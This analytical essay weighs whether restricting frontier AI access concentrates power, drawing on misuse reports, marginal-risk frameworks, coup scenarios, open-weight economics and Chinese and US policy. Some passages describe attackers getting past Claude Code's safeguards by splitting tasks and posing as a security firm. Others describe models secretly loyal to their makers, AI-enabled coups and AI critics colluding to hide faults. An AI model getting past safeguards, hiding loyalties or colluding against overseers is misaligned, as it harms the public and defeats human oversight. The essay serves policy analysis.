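Bengio and colleagues conclude from AI companies' security analyses that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in cyber operations. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and extort money from them. In November it described an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code to target about 30 organisations and got into a few. By Anthropic's estimate the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, though it sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret. The group got past the safeguards by splitting the operation into innocent-looking tasks and posing as a security firm.

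These cases support the second step of the argument, that some people will use a dangerous capability when they have one. Their implications for open weights are less clear. The attackers in both cases used a closed model, so keeping the model on its own servers did not let Anthropic prevent the misuse, but it did let the company notice it, close the accounts and warn others. Nobody can monitor privately run copies of open models this way, so the public record is skewed towards closed models, and it is impossible to tell from it which kind attackers use more.

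### What does one more release add?

Whether a dangerous capability is a reason to withhold a model depends on the model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond that of existing technology. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) sets out a six-step framework for assessing marginal risk. It applies the framework to earlier studies of misuse and finds that most skipped some of the steps, which helps explain why researchers disagreed.

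A recent case is Beam, an open-weight model that the American company Reflection released in November 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) takes its own marginal-risk approach. The table applies the six steps to Beam for biological weapons, using a 200-question test of routine laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting.

| Step | Question | Beam |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who might misuse the model, and how? | Someone seeks help in making a biological weapon |
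| Existing risk | What could they do without it? | They could download any of 12 other open models that Reflection tested, seven of which scored higher |
| Existing defences | What already stands in their way? | Limits on access to laboratories and pathogens, and checks on orders for DNA |
| Marginal risk | What does the release add? | Apparently little: Beam scored 48.5%, and Kimi K3 scored 59.3% |
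| Ease of defence | Can society cope with anything it adds? | Only through outside defences, since nobody can recall the weights |
| Uncertainty | Which assumptions matter most? | That test scores reflect real help, and that other open models are the right comparison |

This reasoning makes the release of Beam defensible. Anyone who wanted the most capable open model for biology would have had no reason to choose Beam, so withholding it would have protected hardly anyone.

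The main objection is that each release can seem to add little risk compared with the last while the total risk climbs. Reflection rates a model's risk as "Limited" if it does not materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models. Suppose developers may always publish a model that scores up to two points above the best one available. After 20 such releases, the best open model could be 40 points better without any release breaking the rule. Something like this has already begun. OpenAI defended gpt-oss in 2025 partly by arguing that it added little to existing open models, and gpt-oss is now one of the models in Beam's comparison. Beam scored 15.5 points above a reference level that already exceeds the median human expert's score.

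Researchers could expose the accumulation by comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as what people can do using the internet alone, which the trials with novices use, or the open models available on a chosen date. Zhang cautions that shared baselines are often difficult to establish. A fixed baseline would also measure how dangerous the whole stock of open models has become, which a developer cannot change by withholding one ordinary model. Restriction makes the most difference for the first open model to cross a dangerous threshold, because restricting similar models after its release achieves little.

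### Which capabilities does the argument cover?

The argument is strongest for help with pathogens that spread from person to person, because a single release could cause a pandemic and defence is slow. In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei worries that capable models could quickly turn pandemic-level viruses into weapons, while defending against them would take years even in the best case, as it did with Covid-19 vaccines. The evidence that models give novices much practical help is weak. But the trials tested old models and no experts, and a developer that waits for clear proof before restricting such a capability may already have published a model that has it. This supports restricting a narrow part of biology even before the evidence is conclusive.

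The case for restricting access has the opposite strengths and weaknesses for computer intrusion. The capability is proven and attackers already use AI, but most victims recover and defenders can repair the flaws they find. This is a good reason to delay wide access while defenders make those repairs, but a weaker reason to restrict it permanently. The balance could change if attacks are cheap to repeat. At $50 a run, an attacker could make a thousand attempts for $50,000. Many moderate attacks on hospitals or power companies at once could add up to a catastrophe, which is the other kind of easy destruction that Bostrom describes.

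Radiological and nuclear weapons depend on scarce materials, so guarding those materials probably does more good than restricting models. Fraud, propaganda and fake images do real harm, but one user can rarely cause a mass catastrophe with them, and the tools are already widespread. The case for restriction doesn't extend to ordinary programming, research or office work. Restricting access also doesn't protect anyone from a government that trains its own models.

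But a single frontier model has all these abilities. Unless developers can reliably remove the few dangerous ones, restricting those abilities means restricting the whole model, including the many uses the argument doesn't apply to.

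## How strong is the case that restriction concentrates power?

A ruler who wants to crush his opponents has always needed other people's cooperation. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to run the state, and most of the public has to keep working and paying taxes. In August 1991, Soviet hard-liners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but their coup collapsed within three days, partly because an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament.

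Rulers' need for human cooperation is a check on their power, and AI that could do the work of soldiers and officials would weaken it. Amodei writes in his January essay that autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and that people often have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be. AI would have no such limits. Democracies could lose some protection too, because a handful of people could operate tools that once required a large staff. Amodei's main fear about autonomous weapons is that too few people will have their "fingers on the button".

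Suppose that a seizure of power requires 100 officers to obey, and that each independently has a 5% chance of refusing. The chance that they all obey is about 0.6%. If AI cuts the number of officers needed to five, that chance rises to 77%. Real officers influence one another, and a plotter can replace some of those who refuse, so the true figures would differ. But many slightly reluctant people can be a stronger check than a few very reluctant ones.

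Opponents of restriction often start from this danger. To reach their conclusion, they also have to show that restricting access makes it worse.

### Three routes to a coup

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a small group, or even one person, could use very advanced AI to take over a country, including an established democracy.

A head of state or military commander could replace people with AI systems that obey only him. This could begin for ordinary reasons, since automated forces may be cheaper and faster than human ones. The danger is that these systems will carry out illegal orders that human officers could refuse.

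The leaders of an AI company could also train a model to be secretly loyal to them while it appears to serve its users. If the model passed its security tests, an army might install it in autonomous weapons that later turned on the government. A model that helps to build its successors could pass the loyalty on to them.

Senior people at a developer or in government could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers. They could use it to gain power gradually until they were strong enough to stage a coup.

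Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, then democracies that are competitive in AI, then undemocratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies. He admits that the last is awkward to say as the head of one. These companies have the data centres, the frontier models and the most expertise, and some of them talk to tens or hundreds of millions of users every day. They lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, and much of what they would need to do to seize power would be illegal or very suspicious. But he thinks a company could use its products to brainwash its users, and that the governance of AI companies deserves a lot of scrutiny.

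Nobody has yet staged a coup of this kind. The argument is a forecast about AI that can replace most of the people a government depends on, and its details are uncertain. Davidson and colleagues also propose remedies that don't require developers to publish any weights. They want rules against misuse inside AI projects, audits for hidden loyalties, and access to frontier systems for several independent parties, and they want governments to buy critical systems from more than one supplier.

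### When the economy no longer needs people

Power could also concentrate without a coup. Companies need people as workers and customers, and governments need them as taxpayers, so both have a selfish reason to pay for education, wages and public services. Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that this reason would disappear if AI did most or all human work.

They draw a comparison with rentier states, which get most of their income from a resource such as oil instead of taxes. These states often do worse than more diverse economies at raising ordinary people's living standards, because the government doesn't depend on a productive population. In an earlier version of the essay, Drago argued that artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most human work) would be more like coal or oil than the plough or the computer, because only very wealthy organisations could develop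 it and a few would control it.

Drago and Laine don't consider this outcome inevitable. On the Limitless Podcast, Drago described the curse as a set of incentives and said that powerful actors would not necessarily neglect people. Norway became rich from oil and kept its welfare state, helped by democratic institutions that predated its oil industry. People who lose their jobs can still vote, so the outcome depends heavily on whether elections still work. Drago and Laine want to strengthen democratic institutions and keep people economically relevant.

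This argument gives only limited support to open access. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an earlier essay that became part of the series, stresses that capital includes physical assets such as factories and data centres, not just money. If machines did nearly all the work, their owners could become independent of everyone else even if every model were free to download. Restricting models could worsen this problem by reducing the number of owners who can use them profitably, but restriction isn't the root cause.

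### How restriction could widen the gap

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) makes the most direct case against restriction. Jeremy Howard, a data scientist and a founder of the research group fast.ai, wrote it in response to a white paper that proposed safety standards for frontier models and possibly a licensing system.

He argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never cause harm, just as no manufacturer can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. A regulator who insists on such a guarantee will therefore have to keep the model itself from the public and allow only a limited service. People inside the company can still fine-tune the full model, study its internal workings and use it to build the next one, so their lead grows. Anyone else who wants power then has a strong reason to steal the weights, pay to train a rival model, or get a senior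 job at the company or the licensing agency, while honest people without much money are left with the limited service.

Howard argues that if AI progress stalls, ordinary laws can deal with the harm and licensing is unnecessary, but if AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, licensing gives a few organisations control of it. He would instead regulate dangerous uses, require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and secure equipment such as DNA printers.

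The dilemma omits the possibility that AI becomes dangerous enough to justify some restrictions well before it is powerful enough to let its owners rule everyone else. Evidence on cyberattacks has since made that possibility important. Howard also wrote that "we have time", citing a forecast that put the chance of transformative general AI by 2043 below 1%. Progress since then has made that forecast a poor reason to wait.

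His cost figures are also out of date. He estimated that training a top model cost about $100 million, which the smallest company on a list of the world's 2,000 largest could afford. By 2026 the full cost had reached billions, according to *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026). The increase helps his case because fewer organisations can now escape a restriction by training their own model, but it also weakens it because power at the frontier would be fairly concentrated even without restrictions.

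Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, accepts that AI could help people make biological weapons. But he objects that a few companies increasingly decide who can work at the frontier and what they may study, which he calls a "permissioned frontier". He points to the early internet, where engineers chose open protocols that let people build without asking an established company for permission. The comparison has limits, because using a protocol costs almost nothing and training a frontier model costs billions. Konwinski recognises this, and asks for a well-funded public research effort rather than unconditional openness.

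### Single points of failure

A few dominant suppliers can be dangerous even if none of them wants power. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) notes that when many products rely on the same model, an attacker who finds one flaw can exploit it in all of them. It compares this to the computer worms of the 2000s, which spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows.

They also call nonproliferation brittle. A society that relies on keeping AI in few hands may neglect its other defences, leaving it badly exposed if someone leaks the weights, a method for controlling the model fails, or an adversary trains its own model.

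In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) estimate that nonproliferation can delay the spread of a capability by only a few months. To delay it longer, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and even hosted access to capable ones, probably through licences. As new dangerous technologies arrived, the government could gain lasting control over what citizens and companies may build and publish.

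One of Kapoor and Narayanan's own examples shows that governments don't always go that far. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill to criminalize distributing any bomb-making instructions online. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that short-term restrictions may help defenders, and they don't treat every control as equally dangerous.

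These arguments and the case about coups assume different futures, so they don't simply add up. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually and remain under human control, much like earlier technologies. They concede that if it became superintelligent, the openness they recommend could make it harder to control. Davidson and colleagues worry about AI that surpasses people at most things. A reader who finds coups enabled by superhuman AI plausible therefore has less reason to accept Narayanan and Kapoor's case for openness, though a single point of failure is dangerous in either future.

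### Restricting the public and hoarding inside

"Restricting access" can mean keeping the public from downloading a model, or it can mean that a company or government secretly keeps a much stronger model for itself. The coup argument is mainly about the secret model. The table shows how the two can vary independently.

| | The developer has nothing much stronger inside | The developer has a much stronger model inside |
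|---|---|---|
| The public can download the best released model | Others can hold the same capability, and nobody can withdraw it | Others hold a weaker model, and the developer keeps its secret advantage |
| The public can use the best released model only through a service | Others can use the capability until the developer cuts them off | The developer has a secret advantage and also controls what others use |

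The danger of a coup through exclusive access depends more on how long a developer keeps its best model to itself than on whether it publishes weights. A company could publish the weights of last year's model and still dominate everyone with this year's. If it instead sold access to its best model on the day training finished, it would have no secret lead, even without publishing the weights.

The other routes to a coup depend even less on public downloads. Publishing a model's weights wouldn't change whose orders an army's robots follow. It might help outsiders find a hidden loyalty, but only in the published model and only if they knew how to look.

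Still, restricting public access can lead to hoarding in several ways, the simplest of which is delay. If a developer has to test a model for six months before release but may use it internally in the meantime, the public falls six months behind. If the model doubles the pace of the developer's research, the developer makes as much progress in those six months as it used to make in a year. Both Howard and Amodei expect AI to help build better AI and so widen the leader's advantage. Howard concludes that nobody should have exclusive access, while Amodei concludes that an authoritarian country must not build such AI first.

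Restriction can also weaken the commercial pressure to release. Today a company that holds back its best model risks losing customers to rivals. If licensing or a ban on open weights removed some of those rivals, the company could wait longer. Some pressure would remain, because a developer that spends billions on training needs revenue, but it is weaker in a market of two or three companies than in one of ten.

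The case that restriction concentrates power is clearest when a rule stops outsiders from doing what the developer does itself. In June 2026, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) drew attention to a passage in Anthropic's documentation for its new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had made the models less effective at helping users develop frontier language models, including at helping them design training systems, because, it said, recent models could speed up their own development. It would not tell users when the limit applied.

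After researchers objected, Anthropic quickly agreed to stop hiding the limits, as Goldman (2026) reported on 10 June in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. The company apologised and said it would make the limits visible, according to Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, but it did not remove them. Konwinski objects less to the decision than to Anthropic's assumption that it was entitled to decide.

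Howard, whom Willison quotes, responded that a company that wants to slow AI's self-improvement should stop using its own best model for frontier research and let everyone else use it. He said the frontier would then, by definition, not advance. That doesn't follow, since a rival could use the model to build a better one. His proposal would do more to reduce the imbalance of power than to slow AI down. But he is right that restricting only outsiders does little to slow the leading company and increases its advantage over everyone else.

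Even without restrictions, a company may keep a model secret to protect a commercial lead or because it lacks the computing power to serve the public, so banning restrictions wouldn't prevent hoarding. The case that restriction concentrates power is strongest when a rule is broad, lasts a long time and exempts the developer's own use. It is much weaker for a narrow limit, such as one on help with dangerous viruses, that also applies inside the company.

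### Are a few developers easier to oversee?

Supporters of restriction can argue that concentration makes oversight possible. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that this argument is appealing for superintelligent AI, since a government could monitor a handful of developers. Inspectors could visit five companies, test their models for hidden loyalties and check how staff use them, but they couldn't do this for everyone who had downloaded a model.

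However, oversight works only if inspectors are competent and independent, and most people who know frontier models well work for the developers. Asawa and Gonzalez contrast this with nuclear weapons programmes, which were also secret, but enough independent scientists understood the physics to warn the public and challenge government policy. Fewer and fewer outsiders understand the most capable AI systems, and broad restrictions could reduce their number further unless they exempted independent researchers.

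Government inspection also helps little when the person seizing power runs the government. *How powerful AIs get cheap*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes a proposal to have one powerful AI project but spread control within it. Governments already do something similar with nuclear weapons. Many people in the chain of command would have to cooperate to turn the weapons against the public, and the state can still stop others from acquiring them.

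AI makes most of the people in a chain of command unnecessary. A long chain would survive only if the law and the system's design required several people to approve important orders, and if a leader couldn't easily remove that requirement. Amodei suggests that oversight of the most powerful military systems may need to involve branches of government other than the executive. This could limit the power of a single project, but the limit would depend entirely on one set of institutions continuing to enforce it.

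The companies' control over their users also has limits. Krikorian (2026) argues in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path* that a developer can revoke access only for its own customers, and that the attackers Amodei fears were never customers. Krikorian is the chief technology officer of Mozilla, which signed the July letter. His claim goes too far, since the criminal and the spies whom Anthropic caught in 2025 were using its service. But a determined attacker can switch to an open model, while a hospital or a newspaper that has built its work around a closed one may find it hard to leave. The power to cut people off may therefore affect legitimate users more than attackers.

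### Would wide access arm tyrants too?

Spreading AI capability also gives it to people who want to dominate others. Amodei notes that some undemocratic countries have large data centres but no company that can train a frontier model. Publishing a frontier model's weights would let these countries run it at scale.

Letting citizens download the same model as their government wouldn't make the two sides equal. A dissident might use it to secure a phone or get around censorship. The government could run thousands of copies to read everyone's messages, and it would also have the police, the cameras and the official records. Equal access to the weights gives a greater advantage to whoever was already strong when an application depends more on computing power and private data.

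Howard replies that restrictions won't keep AI from such governments anyway, because they can steal a model or pay to train one. That is more convincing for rich states than for poor ones, and even delaying their access might matter. A better reply comes from Amodei's own essay. He warns that even if several states had equally powerful AI and none could conquer the others, each could still repress its own people, who would have no powerful AI to defend themselves with. That is a reason to give ordinary people strong models. A foreign company could offer one as a service without handing the weights to their government, but the government could block the service much more easily than it could find every downloaded copy.

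## Do open weights spread power in practice?

A government can't easily find every downloaded copy of a model, but a copy gives power only to someone who can use it. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes open weights as the only way an AI can truly be the user's property. Many users adapt the models they download. By March 2026 they had made more variants of Alibaba's models than of Google's and Meta's combined, according to figures in *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. But owners still need chips to run a model and people who can operate it, and a business also needs customers and data.

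### What it takes to run a downloaded model

Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, lists its format as 4 bits (half a byte) per parameter, so the weights take up about 1.4 terabytes. A computer has to hold them in memory to run the model. With accelerators (specialised AI processors) that have 80 gigabytes of memory each, this takes 1,400 ÷ 80 = 17.5, rounded up to 18. At $25,000 each, the price Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues used for Llama, 18 accelerators would cost $450,000 before servers and electricity. The model also needs memory for the text it is working on, so in practice it needs more than 18 accelerators.

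K3 activates 104 billion parameters for each token, according to the model's documentation, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. That is less than 4% of its total. This saves computation but not much memory, because the next token may need a different part of the network.

| Model | Parameters | Size at 4 bits each | Hardware with enough memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical small model | 8 billion | 4 GB | A laptop |
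| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | About 120 billion | 60 GB | One 80 GB accelerator |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | 1 trillion | 500 GB | Two desktop computers with 512 GB each |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 18 accelerators with 80 GB each |

Alpha Insights reports that one enthusiast ran Kimi K2.5 on a desktop machine at 24 tokens a second, which is fast enough for one person but not for a company. Four such machines would have room for K3, so a determined individual isn't completely shut out. But Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that running the most capable models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. A small model on a laptop gives its owner privacy and independence, but it can't compete with an opponent's frontier model.

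Most users will never buy this hardware, because they can pay a company to host an open model for them. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found 16 companies offering DeepSeek-V3 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many models. Only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4 had five outlets, all charging the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set it. If one host of an open model raises its price or closes a customer's account, the customer can use the same model through another host.

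Publishing the weights can also help the developer. *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Once the weights were public, other companies could serve the customers that Moonshot couldn't.

### Do open models restrain the large developers?

Competition among hosts keeps open models cheap. In summer 2025, they cost an average of $0.23 per million tokens on OpenRouter, weighted by use, compared with $1.86 for closed models. Open models scored about 90% as well as closed models on a test of graduate-level science. Yet Nagle and Yue found that closed models handled about 80% of the tokens and took about 96% of the revenue.

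Some customers paid more for a model that did worse on benchmarks. Alibaba's Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on tests of science and programming at about a tenth of the price, but customers used GPT-4.1 far more. Nagle and Yue estimate that switching from closed models to better and cheaper open ones would have saved customers $24.8 billion across the market in 2025.

That estimate is rough, because it scales up from a platform with less than 1% of the market and counts only price and benchmark scores. Customers may also trust a brand, find switching difficult or avoid foreign models, and the data can't show which of these mattered. Still, the result was discouraging for anyone who hoped open models would restrain the large developers, because a cheap rival can do that only if customers are willing to leave.

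Many customers have since left closed models, at least on OpenRouter. The investor Tunguz reports in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* that open-weight models accounted for 69.1% of the tokens there by mid-2026. Their share of spending is probably much smaller. If they still cost about a sixth as much as closed models, the average ratio in Nagle and Yue's data, they would bring in roughly a quarter of the revenue. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers and companies who can switch easily. Its figures leave out chatbot subscriptions, where the closed developers are strong, and models that people run on their own machines.

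The leading closed developers can still charge a premium. Xinhua reported that using K3 through Moonshot's API costs a third as much as using Claude Fable 5, for comparable performance in coding. Open models probably do more to limit what a company can charge for abilities that others have matched than what it can charge for being first. Nathan Lambert, who writes the blog Interconnects, predicts that a few frontier developers will form an oligopoly like today's cloud market, while open models create more value overall but spread the revenue among many businesses.

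### The critique of "open" AI

Lower prices don't necessarily spread power. Widder, Whittaker and West (2024), in *Why ‘open’ AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, argue that openness alone does not disturb the concentration of power in AI. They examine the models, data, labour, software frameworks and computing power that go into an AI system. Publishing a model lets outsiders inspect it, reuse it and build on it, but doesn't change who controls the other resources. A start-up with a free model may still have to rent chips from a large cloud company.

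Widder and colleagues also object to borrowing the word "open" from free software. A programmer with a program's source code can usually change any part of it and rebuild it on an ordinary computer. Someone with only a model's weights can fine-tune the model, but can't retrace how the developer made it or afford to repeat the training. Companies can therefore take credit for openness while keeping the resources that matter most. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) calls this view "open washing" and weighs it against the real opportunities that open models give their users.

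The critique was stronger in 2024, when the best-known open models came from Meta, one of the largest technology companies in the world. Since then, start-ups such as Moonshot and DeepSeek have taken customers from much richer rivals by publishing their weights, so openness has changed who supplies models.

The argument about computing power has held up better. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, considers computing power the deciding factor as Chinese and American models approach parity. Open weights take some power from the company that trained the model, but part of that power goes to the companies that sell and rent out chips.

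Copying the leaders may also be getting harder. Developers of open models have often used distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a closed one. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* explains that the valuable part of building coding agents is now the complex practice environments in which a model learns, which companies can hide much more easily than a model's answers. Someone who has a model's weights can use it, but still lacks what is needed to build the next generation.

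### Who will publish the next model?

Users of open models therefore depend on somebody continuing to release them. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most of the capable ones are Chinese, including GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. There are American alternatives, such as Beam, but fewer of them.

Companies that publish their models can stop doing so. In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) used data from the download site Hugging Face to estimate the costs and benefits to a developer of publishing a model. The short-term benefits covered less than half of the immediate costs, so developers must be publishing mainly for longer-term reasons. A company might stop once it has won enough customers or given up on winning them.

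China's government has its own reasons to allow the releases. Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy, lists attention for Chinese start-ups, goodwill abroad, business for Chinese cloud companies and pressure on expensive American rivals. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) adds that open weights help make up for China's shortage of computing power and give its chipmakers a model to design for.

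Beijing has not settled how open China's AI models should be. In early July 2026 the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options included barring public release, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Nine days after news of the talks broke, President Xi Jinping encouraged open source in a public speech that also called for monitoring and emergency response systems to keep AI secure. Webster reads the speech as a sign of unresolved tension, and thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests could eventually push Beijing towards tighter control. In August Cheung and Wang saw a tiered system emerging, in which developers could release basic models freely, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive ones would stay in China.

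On 16 October the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover deploying abroad any model that contains restricted technology, but not access through websites, apps or APIs. Open-source exports would get simplified licensing, and technology already in the public domain would be exempt. The draft would also ban exports of the core technology behind some models and agents, including agents that serve national defence, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Public consultation closed on 15 November.

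The draft is far from a ban on open weights. But it could require a licence for them, which nobody can cut off once they are downloaded, while leaving alone access that a Chinese company can cut off at any time. Even if licences are easy to get, the government could refuse one. *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion column in The Straits Times, concludes that Beijing is not stopping the flow of models but is making clear that it can.

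The US government also influences the supply of open weights. Radar Digital's *US restrictions delay Z.ai and Moonshot AI models* (2026) reports that limits on chips and measures against distillation may delay GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4 until 2027. Moonshot estimates that the time between its major releases could double.

### Countries without a frontier developer

For most countries, the alternative to open weights is a hosted model from abroad, and a foreign government can restrict access to it. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, though it later reversed the decision. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, this was the first time the United States had applied such controls to a model rather than to chips. The day after the department imposed the controls, Z.AI released GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence and advertised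 it as free of borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published its own model, built on Alibaba's Qwen.

Rio's model is a good example of what open weights offer a government that could never afford to train a frontier model. Such a government can adapt a strong model to its own needs, keep its citizens' data on its own machines, and continue using the model if a foreign supplier withdraws. In this sense, AI sovereignty, meaning a country's control over the AI it relies on, is much cheaper than it used to be.

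It is also incomplete. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, written by Vivek Chilukuri for the American think tank CNAS, treats China's October draft as a sign that Beijing's long support for open weights may be shifting. If the releases stopped, Rio would keep the model it has, but that model would fall another year behind the frontier each year. The city would then have to find another supplier or go back to renting.

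Chinmayi Sharma, writing in Lawfare in September, compares open weights to the subsidised telecoms equipment that Chinese companies once supplied to poorer countries. Customers accept the cheap equipment, then come to depend on the supplier for everything around it. Ethiopia needed years, and a second Chinese supplier, to regain some bargaining power over its own network. The comparison probably overstates how much users depend on a model's supplier, since replacing a model on a server is much easier than replacing a national phone network. It fits better if a country also buys the supplier's chips, cloud service and technical support, because it can't download those.

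Countries can reduce this dependence by using models from several developers and by building or sharing data centres. Neither fully replaces the ability to train a model, but a government with its own computing power and a choice of three suppliers is in a much stronger position than one with neither.

### Do authoritarian states gain more?

Open weights help repressive governments as well as city halls, and a government with data centres can do more with the weights than a dissident can. Webster also doubts that open models threaten the Chinese Communist Party, because a dissident in China with a private model still has to pass identity checks to get online, and the authorities still watch the platforms where dissidents could reach a large audience.

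The models can also carry a government's influence abroad. Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, warns that the Chinese Communist Party's control of information is built into Chinese models and spreads as other countries adopt them. Open weights have an advantage over a hosted Chinese service because users can test the model and fine-tune it to answer questions it used to avoid. But a slight slant across thousands of ordinary answers is harder to notice than a refusal to discuss a banned subject, and few users will look for it.

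Closing the models wouldn't remove all of these drawbacks. If China kept the most sensitive models at home, it could still use them, but everyone else would lose access. Withholding weights would mainly hold back repressive states that have data centres but no frontier developer.

### Which kinds of power spread?

Open weights do most to spread the power to refuse a developer's terms. After a model is published, neither the developer nor the government it answers to can dictate the model's price, forbid a use or take it away. Anyone with modest skill and some rented hardware can also adapt the model. This matters most to people who would otherwise depend on a single supplier.

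Even with open weights, only those who have the chips can act on a large scale, and only the few companies that can pay for the training can build the next model. Publishing an old model does nothing about a stronger one that its developer keeps secret. A handful of companies and two governments can also decide whether there will be another open model worth downloading. Banning open weights would give developers back their veto without reducing anyone's control over chips or training. But people who count on open weights to keep the powerful in check also need their own computing power and more than one developer willing to publish.

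## Would many AI systems keep one another in check?

People who favour a multipolar world expect AI systems with different makers and owners to restrain any that misbehave, provided that several developers each have a strong model and enough chips to run it. A rival's model could help investigators find a hidden loyalty, win customers away from a dishonest product, or defend a network that another model is attacking. The blocking calculation at the start depends on the same expectation, since it assumes that any rival might resist and that all of them decide independently. Researchers disagree about whether real AI systems would behave this way.

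### Many services instead of one mind

Much early writing on AI safety imagined advanced AI as a single agent with its own goals. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler proposed an alternative he calls comprehensive AI services, in which very capable AI consists of many systems that each provide a service, and one of those services is developing better AI. Companies could still build agents, but in a 2018 EA Global talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, he described them as products of the technology rather than its centre.

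Drexler points out that plans for making a single powerful agent safe tend to require that agent to dominate, so that it can suppress unsafe competitors everywhere in the world. Carrying out such a plan would concentrate power about as far as it can go.

In *The Open Agency Model*, he instead proposes dividing large, risky tasks among separate systems under human guidance. Suppose a city wants a flood barrier. Several models could draft plans, models from other makers could look for faults in them, officials could choose one, and other systems could each carry out part of it. A model with a hidden aim would have to hide it from all the critics, and no system would both make the plan and carry it out.

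The AI critics might cooperate to hide a fault. Drexler thinks this becomes harder as their number grows, since even among people a defector can ruin a large conspiracy. Developers could also make the systems deliberately different from one another, which he thinks would almost guarantee that a plot failed. A skeptic quoted in the same discussion doubted that anyone can divide intelligence this way, arguing that either the separate services would be too weak to matter or one would be capable enough to pose the whole safety problem by itself. A reader of *The Open Agency Model* objected that good parts can make a bad whole, as when decent people work for a harmful corporation.

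### One Western project or several?

Drexler is mainly concerned with how to divide up a task. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, who also helped write the report on AI-enabled coups, considered whole developers in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). The paper responds to proposals to merge all Western work on artificial general intelligence into a single project.

They argue that a merger would remove the rivals best able to catch wrongdoing. A rival developer has the expertise to notice that a model is secretly loyal to its makers, and a commercial reason to say so. A merger would also remove the commercial pressure to release strong models. And a single project would probably grow closer to the US government than several projects could, partly because there is only one president, whose attention is limited.

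A single project could have similar protections, for example by letting many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them. But that would be a policy a later leader could drop, whereas companies in a competitive market have to sell to survive.

A merger would have advantages too. It would end racing between Western companies, though teams inside the project might still compete. The merged project would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to spend on each, but it would also be a more tempting target for thieves. Pooling all the chips might lengthen the American lead over China and give the project time to slow down at the most dangerous moment, or it might provoke China to centralise, speed up, and try to steal or sabotage the work.

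Hadshar and Davidson are very unsure, but conclude that a single project would probably be worse than several because it would concentrate power. They also think the number of projects matters less than how well they are governed. Part of the disagreement is about how likely misaligned AI is to cause a catastrophe. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance below 10%, which they say is lower than many of their colleagues' estimates. Someone who puts it at 50% could accept all their points about power and still want a single project, if it did reduce racing.

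In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, argued more broadly for spreading power among many groups. He does not want any one group to control superhuman AI, however good its intentions. But he doubts that a balance among many AI developers would last by itself, because Ethereum's developers have had to work constantly to keep parts of their network from centralising. That is one reason he favours defensive acceleration.

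### How a world of rivals could fail

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asked what would happen if no single AI or government became dominant. He expected that owners could copy digital workers until wages fell to roughly the cost of running one more copy. People with capital might live well, and everyone else would depend on charity or redistribution. He also thought this balance of power might be temporary, since a later breakthrough could let one power overtake the rest.

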